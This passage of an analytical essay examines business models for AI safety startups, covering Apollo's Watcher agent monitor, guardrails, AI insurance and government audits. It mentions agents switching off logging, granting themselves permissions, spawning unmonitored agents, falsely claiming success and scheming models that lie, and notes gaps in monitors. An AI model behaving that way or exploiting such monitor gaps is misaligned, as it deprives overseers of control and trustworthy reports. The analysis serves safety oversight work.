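Hobbhahn considers agent monitoring the product most likely to transfer, and Apollo is trying to sell it through Watcher. Apollo launched Watcher in February 2026 with Tailscale, a networking company whose gateway collects the logs of an organisation's AI agents (Apollo Research, *Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026). Watcher now works with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It has access to the user's request, the agent's messages and each action the agent proposes.

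Before an agent runs a command, Watcher applies fixed rules that approve harmless actions, such as reading a file, and reject some dangerous ones. A small, cheap model checks the remaining actions and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, which scores their severity from 1 to 10. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, the rules approve or reject 55 per cent of actions in the company's own use, and about 6 per cent reach the stronger model. Out of 10,000 actions, Watcher would block fewer than ten.

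| Severity | Examples | When Watcher can block the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Running tests; installing a well-known package that the task did not mention | Never |
| 4–6 | Reading a password file without needing to; skipping the team's review of shared code | Only under strict settings |
| 7–8 | Overwriting colleagues' work; creating an unmonitored helper agent with broad permissions | Under permissive settings too |
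| 9–10 | Exposing passwords; sending money; giving away the company's private code | Always |

A second set of monitors periodically reviews whole sessions for patterns that a single action wouldn't reveal, such as an agent that drifts off its task or says it has finished without checking that it has. Security staff set the company's rules and see the results on a dashboard, while engineers can adjust whatever the rules leave open.

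Apollo's scoring system is more relevant to extreme risk than the list of everyday accidents suggests. It separates damage to files and systems from evidence that the agent no longer follows the user's intentions. An agent that switches off its own logging may have damaged nothing yet, but it has made its next action harder to catch. Apollo says most failures today are ordinary damage, but it expects loss of control over the agent itself to become the main kind of failure as agents work longer without supervision. Watcher already looks for agents that weaken oversight, give themselves new permissions or start other agents outside the monitor's view. A lab would want to catch the same behaviour in its internal deployment.

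In Apollo's tests, Watcher flagged 92.9 per cent of actions with a severity of 8 to 10 and did not block any harmless ones. It caught everything at levels 9 and 10 but missed some actions at level 8. That level includes some large but ordinary accidents, but it is also where Apollo puts agents that are plausibly deceptive, evasive or weakening future control. Watcher was therefore less reliable at the level that bears most on the gravest risks.

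The tests also provide little evidence of how Watcher would perform against a determined adversary. Apollo planted failures in records of real coding sessions, using AI models to produce most of the severity labels and over 100 human judgements to check them. This is a sensible way to measure how well Watcher catches known failures. An agent that knew about Watcher and tried to evade it would be a much harder test, and no outsider seems to have published one.

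Watcher may help most through what Apollo learns from building it. The company has reported that a monitor performs better when it can see more of the agent's earlier work, and worse when the agent's own messages are removed. It publishes such findings partly to help labs improve their own monitors. It has also attacked two of those monitors, Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review, according to summaries listed alongside Apollo Research's *Apollo’s product vision* (2026). Apollo found vulnerabilities in Codex's auto-review and is working with OpenAI to fix them. Building a product for ordinary companies has thus helped the labs too, though Apollo's earlier work for labs probably helped it get permission to test their monitors.

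After these exercises, Apollo said it would move away from attacking labs' monitors from outside and focus mainly on embedded evaluations, which give a fuller picture. So the company with perhaps the best case that its enterprise work also helps reduce the gravest risks still thinks it needs people inside the labs.

Whether deployers will pay is also uncertain. Apollo offers a free version of Watcher and sells an enterprise version, but it has not announced any paying customers or revenue figures. Free users can provide useful data about failures, but they don't show that the business can fund the research.

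### Guardrails and hallucination checks

Guardrails against manipulated inputs vary more in how much they reduce the gravest risks. Filters that look for prompt injection would do little about a model that schemes on its own initiative, because there is no hostile text to find. Limits on an agent's actions help more. Suppose a company lets an agent answer customers' emails and look up orders, but not send files to outsiders. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't use it to leak files, and a misaligned agent can't leak them either, unless it is clever enough to get around the restriction. A founder who cares about extreme risk should therefore prefer to sell products that limit what agents can do.

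Filters against harmful requests can directly reduce the risk that people use AI to make weapons, but mostly when a lab installs them. Someone who wants help with a dangerous virus has no reason to use a bank's chatbot if the same model is available through an application with weaker filters. A filter at the lab covers all of these applications. Testing banks' filters could still make a startup better at testing labs' filters, a service labs already buy.

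A hallucination check compares a model's answer with a trusted source, such as whether a refund rule quoted by a chatbot appears in the company's policy. McKinsey's survey suggests a large market for it, since inaccuracy was the most common worry. But of the three products, it has the weakest link to the gravest risks. It catches a model that makes things up, but a scheming model may knowingly tell a lie that no document contradicts, or say only true things while hiding what it has done.

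A closely related product, which compares an agent's account of its work with the log of what it did, does more to reduce the gravest risks because it can catch false claims of success. A lab that uses AI agents for safety research will badly need this, because it might otherwise release a model based on an experiment that an agent never ran. A company that starts with chatbots could develop such a tool, provided its customers also use agents for long tasks that are hard to check.

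### Safety at every layer

BlueDot argues that protection at the deployer's end is valuable in itself, so its case for selling to deployers depends less on transfer. It compares AI requests to card payments, which pass from the shop's terminal through a payment processor and a card network to the customer's bank, and some fraud may be easier to stop along the way. A request to an AI application likewise passes through filters, software that chooses a model, and monitoring tools, as well as the lab's own safeguards. An agent's actions may pass through several more services before they affect anyone.

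The analogy works well for an agent that a company has deployed. If Claude Code tries to delete a production database, Anthropic's safeguards, Watcher and the database's own permissions could each stop it. None has to be perfect, as long as they don't all fail in the same way.

The comparison with card payments works badly for dangers inside a lab. A card payment can't move money without going through the network, but a model can do harm without passing through any deployer's software. A deployer's monitor can't detect a training run that rewards deception, or an unreleased model that tampers with its successor. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, grew out of a problem inside OpenAI that no deployer's tool could have detected. Only the lab can stop an agent from leaving, though outside defences can still help if it gets out and attacks someone.

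Banks also have a strong reason to co-operate with the rest of the payment chain, since they can bear the cost of fraud and can often reverse a payment afterwards. A lab may not bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, and nobody could reverse one. More layers at the deployer are worth having, but they can't make up for a missing one at the lab.

### Purchasing conditions

A deployer can't see inside a lab, but a large deployer could refuse to buy until the lab changes its practices. For example, a bank might require a lab to disclose serious incidents that occur during internal deployment, or to give an outside evaluator the right to publish its findings. A growing number of companies already check AI tools before deploying them, and they could make these demands during that step of the purchasing process.

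The public examples mostly concern risks to the buyer. The World Economic Forum describes how Copenhagen and some German federal agencies have begun to move to cloud services under European or national control, to comply with data protection rules and reduce the reach of foreign law. These moves show that big customers will change supplier over a matter of principle. But there seems to be no well-documented case of a company making a purchase depend on how a lab trains its models or supervises its own agents.

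One reason is probably the size of the labs. If a bank spends $20 million a year with a lab that earns $40 billion, it provides 0.05 per cent of the lab's revenue, so the lab can afford to refuse its demand. If the bank then left, it would lose a useful model while its competitors kept it. Even if its demand did make the world safer, the bank would get only a tiny share of the benefit. A hundred such banks acting together would provide 5 per cent of revenue, which a lab would find harder to ignore.

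Safety startups could make a customer's threat to leave a lab more credible. Watcher applies one set of rules to agents from different labs, so a customer can switch without rewriting its security policy. Buyers also have a selfish reason to demand agents that are easier to monitor. Watcher depends on hooks, the points at which an agent lets other software inspect or stop an action, and Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a technical guide to the product, notes that agents differ in what they expose. A security department could plausibly insist on full hooks before it approves an agent. Everyone who uses that agent would benefit, though the lab's internal work would remain hidden.

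### What customers reward

Customers notice a deleted database within minutes, but they may never notice that an agent hid a shortcut. A startup that responds to complaints will therefore get better at preventing visible accidents. Apollo plans to turn sessions that Watcher flags into tests for later versions. This is good engineering, but it teaches Apollo little about failures that nobody flagged.

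Customers also want fewer interruptions and lower bills. Apollo cites a 2025 survey by the security company Snyk in which 80 per cent of developers said they bypassed their organisation's policies on AI code security. Watcher's Lite version adds 1 to 3 per cent to the cost of running an agent, compared with 3 to 5 per cent for the standard version. Lite catches 88.4 per cent of serious failures and misses roughly 60 per cent more than the standard version. A small web business might reasonably accept that, but a lab guarding against sabotage should be willing to pay several times as much for the better monitor.

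Hobbhahn acknowledges this problem in *The case for AGI safety products*, where he imagines a founder who says that building monitors for ordinary failures will teach the company to build better monitors in general. He thinks this could be true, but that a founder who wants more revenue would find it very easy to believe. Watcher depends on the same claim. Apollo could test the claim by keeping a set of sabotage tests that no customer has asked for and publishing whether Watcher's scores on them rise as the commercial product improves.

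A reader of Hobbhahn's post argued for following customers anyway. Successful startups often change direction, the reader said, so founders should first build whatever sells and return to extreme risks a year later with more money and staff. This argument can hold even if work on the first product doesn't transfer to later ones, but only if founders and investors still want to return to extreme risks once the first product is profitable.

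### Faster adoption

Better safety tools might also increase the number of agents in use. Nearly two-thirds of respondents in McKinsey's survey called security and risk the main barrier to fully scaling agents. In its sales material, *Watcher*, Apollo Research offers to lower that barrier with "agents engineers trust enough to leave running". If Apollo succeeds, labs will earn more from their agents and can spend more on training stronger ones, while people may watch the agents less closely.

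But large companies are adopting agents without waiting for good controls. Their use of agents grew quickly in the year to mid-2026, although only about 30 per cent of organisations in McKinsey's survey had reached the third of its four levels of maturity in governing them. A monitor is clearly useful for agents that would have run anyway. Nobody seems to have measured how many additional agents such tools bring into use, so it is hard to say which effect is larger. The objection is strongest against products that mainly make AI more reliable, such as hallucination checks, and weaker against tools for catching hidden misbehaviour, because few companies are probably holding back on agents for fear of scheming.

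### Lab models inside enterprise tools

Selling to deployers makes a startup less dependent on labs for revenue, but the startup may still need their models. By default, Watcher uses an OpenAI model for its quick check and an Anthropic model for its final decision. Either lab could raise its prices or withdraw its model. Watcher could also inherit the models' weaknesses, since a model that misses a certain kind of deception in its own work may miss it in another agent's.

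Apollo tries to reduce the second danger by mixing models from different companies. It has found that OpenAI's models tend to be too suspicious as monitors, while Anthropic's can trust their own reasoning too much. Enterprise customers can also run Watcher on models they host themselves, though the monitor may be less capable. OpenAI supplies models to Apollo, hosts its embedded evaluators and competes with it through Codex auto-review.

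Auto mode and auto-review come with the labs' own coding agents and deal with much the same problem as Watcher. Apollo says each was designed for a single developer with a single agent, whereas Watcher lets a security team enforce one policy across agents from several labs. That advantage is real, but rivals may soon match it. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* describes a competing product that records coding agents' sessions, including the files the agents open and the actions the product blocks. Palo Alto Networks can sell it to companies that already buy its other security software.

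Security companies have also bought several guardrail startups, including Protect AI (bought by Palo Alto Networks) and Lakera (bought by Check Point). Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft include similar filters in their AI platforms. Customers can also build simple tools themselves. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build it with coding agents. Basic filters and dashboards are the easiest safety products to replace in this way. A startup has a better chance with a monitor that catches deception other products miss, but it first has to find customers who will pay for that ability.

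## Can insurers make safety a condition of cover?

An insurer that pays for an AI system's mistakes has a strong reason to find out how safe the system is, because if it relies on a flattering test, it has to pay the resulting claims. A lab may be happy with a flattering test, and a deployer may only want a certificate to show its customers. A safety startup might therefore prefer insurers as customers, if they have enough money at stake to insist on good tests.

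### How cover creates a customer

To set a premium, an insurer estimates how likely a loss is and how much it would cost. The applicant knows far more than the insurer about which models it runs, what they can do and who checks them. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the think tank CSIS, calls this gap the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. Companies with the riskiest systems will be the keenest to buy cover, and any company may become less careful once it is insured.

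The insurer asks for evidence that the applicant can't easily fake, such as an outside test or an audit against a published standard. It can refuse cover without that evidence or charge less to applicants who provide it. Either way, the applicant has a reason to pay a safety startup.

Suppose a software company wants to insure its customer-service agent. The insurer expects a 4 per cent chance each year of a claim costing $3 million, so its average yearly loss is $120,000. To pay out 60 per cent of its premiums in claims, it charges $200,000. If an audit with regular retests persuades the insurer that the chance is only 3 per cent, the average loss falls to $90,000 and the premium to $150,000, a discount of 25 per cent.

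A $50,000 annual discount saves the company $10,000 overall if the audit costs $40,000 a year, but doesn't cover an audit that costs $60,000. At the higher price, a 25 per cent discount saves the company money only if the original premium is above $240,000.

| Premium without an audit | Discount of 25% | Cost of the audit | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $5,000 | $60,000 | Loses $55,000 |
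| $200,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | Loses $10,000 |
| $400,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | Gains $40,000 |

A discount alone will therefore sell audits mainly to companies with large premiums, unless the audits are cheap. Refusing to insure unaudited companies can also persuade those with smaller premiums to buy audits. Suppose a hospital contract would bring the company $300,000 a year before insurance and audit costs, but the hospital only deals with insured suppliers. The company can pay $150,000 for the policy and $60,000 for the audit and keep $90,000. CSIS says business customers routinely insist on proof of insurance, so refusing cover may be the more important way for insurers to create demand for audits.

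How much companies would really pay is unclear. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies. More than 90 per cent said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. For a company that spends $200,000 a year on its existing policies, 10 per cent is $20,000, a third of the cost of the audit in the example.

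### The policies on sale

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has gone furthest in tying cover to tests. Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, founded it with Brandon Wang and Rajiv Dattani. The company raised $15 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC sells mainly to companies that supply AI products to other businesses, and its policies cover losses of up to $50 million and are backed by established insurers.

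To get this cover, a company must obtain a certificate under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. The standard has about 50 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Testers try to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or follow injected prompts, and they repeat the technical tests every quarter. Accredited firms carry out the audit. One of them, Sensiba, says it sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. In February 2026 AIUC insured the voice-AI company ElevenLabs against data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

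AIUC writes the standard, grants the certificates and sells the insurance, so it would earn more in the short run by certifying more companies. But the insurers behind its policies would presumably withdraw if weak certificates led to large claims, which is a better check than most auditors face. The check works only for failures that lead to claims, so AIUC would lose nothing if its certificates were unreliable about deception that nobody discovers.

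Armilla sells AI liability policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The policies cover hallucinations, poor performance and regulatory violations, and Armilla raised the maximum cover to $25 million per organisation in January 2026 (Armilla, 2026). The reinsurer Munich Re has offered AI cover since 2018. It agrees on a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system does worse. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, reports that Munich Re's limit is $50 million and that insurers often use simulated tests to decide whether to sell such policies.

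Some products exclude the most typical deployers. AXA XL offers an AI extension to its cyber policies for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS thinks this is because an insurer can check a model the customer controls much more easily than one the customer rents.

### Insurers' retreat from ordinary policies

Most companies have not bought any of these products, because their ordinary policies don't mention AI and so may already cover it. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of the AI risk insurers carry is in this "silent" cover. A company that believes it is already covered at no extra cost is unlikely to pay for an audit to get more cover.

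In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI losses from corporate policies. Berkley's proposed wording applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose its cover merely because someone suing it claimed that AI was involved. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that the broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have applied to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the requests.

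Insurers that have permission to exclude AI won't necessarily do so. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October 2026 that it would advise its clients to leave any insurer that imposed AI exclusions. As long as some insurers still offer silent cover, a company can avoid an exclusion by switching to one of them, without buying an audit.

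Demand for audits could grow quickly if exclusions become standard and companies notice them. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports that Erin Kenneally, whose startup DLTASKOP sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, says many companies have lost their AI cover without knowing it. She has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but insurance for cyberattacks developed in a similar way. Insurers excluded cyberattacks from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for them. In 2019 Lloyd's began to require insurers to state whether each policy covered cyber losses, and a similar rule for AI would probably help safety startups more than further warnings would.

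### Brundage's case for audits through insurance

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks insurers could push the labs themselves into accepting audits. He founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of frontier models. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he suggests that insurers could refuse to cover companies that rely heavily on a model unless an independent party has evaluated it. Insurers that deal directly with labs could demand audits too. His argument also serves the interests of AIUC, which helps fund AVERI.

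*Frontier AI Auditing* (AVERI, 2026) explains how pressure on deployers might reach the labs. If it is clear who has to pay for AI losses, deployers have a financial reason to prefer audited models. Labs then have a reason to get audited, even if no insurer deals with them directly.

American insurers did something similar with electrical equipment, which was causing fires. They helped to found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 and came to use its mark to decide whether to insure equipment. Lawmakers later wrote the mark into law, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC with contributors from insurers and labs. Manufacturers changed what they made because their customers needed insurance.

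"Insurance moves fast," Brundage says, and seven months after its public launch AIUC insured ElevenLabs. The market for cyber insurance, however, took about 20 years to mature, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two academics who studied it, concluded that it had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, imposed shallow requirements and often paid ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks. CSIS replies that cyber insurers never had good ways to inspect their customers, and that AI insurers could build them from the start. Even if they do, an insurer that requires an expensive inspection can still lose the customer to one that only requires a questionnaire.

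### Too little data, too large a loss

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and AI has produced few comparable ones. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Past claims also become less informative as agents take on longer and harder tasks.

Trout and colleagues propose using test results in place of some of the missing data. They note that by the 1970s insurers of nuclear plants rated the risks accurately despite having seen few accidents, probably because they employed engineers and inspected the plants. This is a good precedent for paying safety startups to test AI systems. But a test might show that an agent obeys 2 per cent of malicious instructions without showing how often criminals will try to misuse it or how much a successful attack will cost. Test results are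 also less reliable when models can detect that they are being tested.

Insurers also depend on most customers not having a loss at the same time. Three providers supply the models for over 80 per cent of business deployments, so a fault in one model could cause thousands of claims at once. If 10,000 customers each claimed $2 million, insurers would owe $20 billion. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover losses in the low tens of billions, though with difficulty. Larger losses, such as those from a collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack, would need government money, and no insurer could compensate anyone for human extinction.

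For now, insurers limit this danger by keeping their policies small and excluding some failures that begin with the model provider, such as large outages. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from upstream failures until insurers can price them. Such exclusions are prudent, but they undermine Brundage's argument. A bank's insurer has much less reason to care how a lab trains its model if the policy doesn't cover losses from the lab's mistakes. The insurer will instead care about things the bank can control, such as the agent's permissions, and pay to have those tested.

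### Labs can do without the cover

The labs' contracts weaken the pressure further. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and other labs have similar terms. The labs make an exception for some intellectual property claims, but a deployer whose agent causes a serious accident will often bear most of the loss, which is partly why deployers need insurance.

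Labs do face large claims. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, and Anthropic is paying its copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have also considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the businesses they cover. A captive can make a lab set money aside for losses, but it provides little outside discipline because the lab controls it.

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells that much. Kvist thinks the planned stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic are drawing attention to this shortage. An insurer might therefore get a lab to accept some tests in return for a policy that reassures investors. But it would struggle to demand anything the lab strongly opposed, such as a delayed release, because losing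 a $300 million policy would be a small loss compared with the revenue from a new model.

Directors and officers insurance, which protects executives from personal liability, could give insurers more influence over safety because executives care about their own money. David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny this protection over a safety problem that a company had reported internally under the White House Accord. That might make executives take the problem seriously, but it might also make them discourage employees from reporting it.

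### What made boiler inspection work

After the American Civil War, steam boilers in the United States were exploding about once every four days, according to Carrier Management (2023). In 1865 the steamboat Sultana sank, killing more than 1,800 people. The next year, business and civic leaders in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It studied why boilers failed, inspected them regularly and insured them, so a factory owner who wanted the insurance had to let the inspector in. Its standards became the usual specifications for designing, building and maintaining boilers, according to Munich Re's *The history of HSB*, a favourable account because Munich Re owns the company.

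Germany developed a similar system after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say a qualified technician could have spotted the fault. After the explosion, more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the first TÜV, as Germany's technical inspection bodies are called.

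Boilers were well suited to this arrangement. One exploded every four days, so an insurer could learn from about 90 explosions a year. An explosion could destroy a factory, but it didn't make boilers in other cities explode. The owner usually lost property and could be killed, so he had good reason to want an inspection. Boilers also wore out gradually, whereas a lab can change the model behind an agent overnight.

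| What helped with boilers | AI agents at deployers | The gravest risks at labs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, similar accidents | More incidents each year, with very different costs | No catastrophe to learn from |
| Losses at one site at a time | Often, unless a shared model fails | One event could harm people everywhere |
| Faults an inspector could find | Many, through tests and logs | Some, if the lab grants access |
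| Owners who bore much of the damage | Often, because labs limit their liability | Most of the harm would fall on others |
| Insurance the owner wanted and could buy | Yes, up to about $50 million | Far less than labs could owe |

Deployers' agents are similar enough to boilers that insurance and inspection are worth trying. Hartford Steam Boiler itself began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026, according to Insure Your Agent's *HSB AI Liability Insurance for Small Businesses* (2026). Fakti's *Insurers argue over who will bear the risk of artificial intelligence* reports that a Hartford Steam Boiler manager has since warned other insurers against adding AI to their cyber policies without assessing the risk. A startup that tests agents or keeps reliable logs of their actions could help insurers assess that risk and check claims.

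The labs' gravest risks have almost none of these features, and insurers have little leverage over labs today. Insurers can influence deployers and the smaller companies that sell AI products to deployers. To influence labs as Hartford influenced boiler makers, insurers would need enough deployers to refuse uninsurable models. But three providers dominate the market, and insurers exclude some of those providers' failures from cover.

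Compulsory insurance could change this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring developers to carry large amounts of cover for specific catastrophic risks and forbidding them to rely only on captives. Labs might then form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators have done. If Google had to help pay for an accident at OpenAI, it would have a strong reason to want OpenAI inspected, and the mutual could pay safety startups to do it. But labs have little reason to accept this requirement voluntarily, so a government would probably have to impose it.

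## What leverage do governments offer, as buyers and as rule makers?

A government can order a lab to accept an inspection, which a bank or an insurer can't do. It can also pay a safety startup to carry out the inspection or write the tests for it. In principle, government work could give a startup income that no lab controls and access that no lab can withdraw. But governments have so far bought little of this work, and most of the audit rules they have written or proposed let the lab choose and pay the auditor.

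### What public institutes buy

The best-documented purchase is by the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. In 2025 it offered €9,080,000 for outside technical help, in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the lots each cover one kind of risk. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post urging safety organisations to bid, lists €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, €1.8 million for loss of control over AI systems, €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.2 million for harmful manipulation. That leaves about €2.3 million for the fifth kind, "sociotechnical" risks such as the erosion of democracy, and the sixth lot.

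Suppliers do similar work for each of these risks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how each harm might happen and at what point a model would become dangerous. They then write new tests that stay private to the Commission, according to its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Secrecy helps keep the tests out of labs' training data, but it presumably also stops a supplier from selling them to anyone else. A startup could therefore finish the contract with more experienced staff but no new product.

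FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it says it will supply descriptions of possible threats, benchmarks for specific scenarios and assessments of frontier models. Its partners include SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and SecureBio, according to SecureBio (2026). Several of them are nonprofits, so a startup that bids for government work may face the same donor-funded competitors it faces when selling to labs. The sums are also small. If six members shared the €1.8 million equally, each would get €300,000, enough to pay one or two specialists for a year.

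SecureBio has won a contract for biological tests from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In Britain, the department responsible for the AI Security Institute published a notice about a commissioned review of the institute's methods for assessing risk (DSIT, 2025). Such a reviewer might never see an unreleased model, but its advice could affect how the institute tests all of them. The institute has about £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. It also has over 100 technical staff, so it can do much of the testing itself.

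A venture-backed startup would struggle to grow on this work. The company in the earlier example needed $150 million in yearly sales to satisfy its investors. To reach that, it would have to win every lot in about fifteen tenders the size of the EU's each year. A nonprofit or small consultancy could operate on much less revenue.

### Access through an institute

An institute can sometimes run a startup's tests on models that the startup couldn't access itself. Suppose a startup writes 50 tasks to find out whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. An institute that has an agreement with a lab to test the lab's next model before release runs the tasks and tells the startup which ones the model solved. The startup signs nothing with the lab, so the lab can't punish it for a bad result by cancelling a contract. Scale AI, which supplies training data, has its own testing agreement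 with the American institute.

Labs have a reason to agree to such tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessors may be especially useful in classified or highly specialised areas, where a developer may lack data or expertise. An intelligence agency, for example, may have information about weapons that no lab could get on its own. Startups whose staff hold security clearances could help turn that information into tests.

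This access is much more limited than an embedded evaluator's. The startup may see only scores, and the institute will probably decide what the startup can publish. The access also depends on the institute's relationship with the lab. When Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, any outside supplier with tests ready for that model would also have lost its chance to run them.

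The EU's position is stronger because it doesn't depend on a lab's consent. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model, request access to it, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability, according to its tender notice. If a contractor's finding led to such a restriction, the contractor would have more influence than any outside evaluator is known to have had at a lab. This doesn't seem to have happened publicly yet.

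The AI Office will need outside help to use these powers well. It has more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That unit has to monitor every developer that sells a powerful model in Europe.

Governments could also use their power as buyers of AI itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that public agencies require audits from the labs whose models they buy, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence. It also recommends that those contracts require explicit insurance for AI risks. A defence ministry is a more important customer than almost any bank, and it could make such demands without a new law. But it might give way if the lab with the best model refused, especially if the ministry feared that a rival country would get ahead.

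### Slow purchases, free tools and political reversals

Public purchasing is slow compared with AI development. Bids for the EU's lots were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, and SecureBio announced its part in the CBRN contract on 3 February 2026. A startup with six months of cash could have run out between its bid and its first payment, and the models it had planned to test might have been out of date by then.

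Public institutes also give away tools that a startup might hope to sell. In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, an open-source framework for building and running evaluations. The user provides tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a method of scoring the answers. Inspect runs the model on the tasks and logs the model's actions. It can also give the model access to tools, such as a command line, in an isolated environment.

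Inspect makes it hard to charge for basic testing software, much as Nvidia's free scanner makes it hard to charge for testing against standard attacks. But a startup that sells the tests themselves can build them on Inspect and save months of engineering. Its customers can also rerun the tests without buying a special platform.

Political support can change faster than a startup can adapt. The British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 and put more emphasis on security. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) notes that by July the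 federal government had reversed course and moved towards evaluating models before release. In September President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This makes new rules more likely. But the Democrats' majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a founder who hired twenty auditors in expectation of a federal law would be taking a serious risk.

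### How a legal duty creates demand

If the law requires audits, a lab has to hire an auditor even if it would rather spend the money on engineers, much as a listed company has to hire an accountant. But the lab usually still chooses the auditor, negotiates the price and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The law therefore guarantees work for auditors as a group, but an auditor that writes a harsh report can still lose the client.

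The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to get independent external evaluations of their riskiest models, including after release. They are exempt if they fail to find a qualified evaluator, or if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe. Signing is voluntary, but it makes it easier to show compliance with the AI Act. At the start of 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers were among those that had not signed. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

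The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator is reasonable while evaluators are so scarce. It also gives startups an opening, because a lab can't easily claim that none was available if several qualified companies have offered to do the work. But the developer still selects the evaluator and normally pays for the evaluation.

### The FRONTIER Act

The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the US federal government decide who can act as a verifier. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total, so a lab couldn't stay under the limit by splitting one model's training into stages.

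The heaviest duties depend on a company's size. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, a developer would count as "large" if it had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "very large" developer would have $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The government could raise these thresholds.

Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and get a yearly independent audit of whether they followed it, according to BillTrack50. Very large developers would also need continuing assessments of whether the plan reduced those risks enough, which only a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) could carry out. These assessments are much more useful than the audits, because a developer can fully comply with a plan that is too weak.

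An under secretary in the Department of Commerce would write the licensing rules within 180 days and supervise the IVOs. Applicants would have to show technical competence and independence from the AI industry, and an IVO could lose its licence for misrepresenting something important or ceasing to be independent. As Restrepo describes the bill, the very large developer would still hire the IVO, so the lab could choose its verifier, but only from those with a licence.

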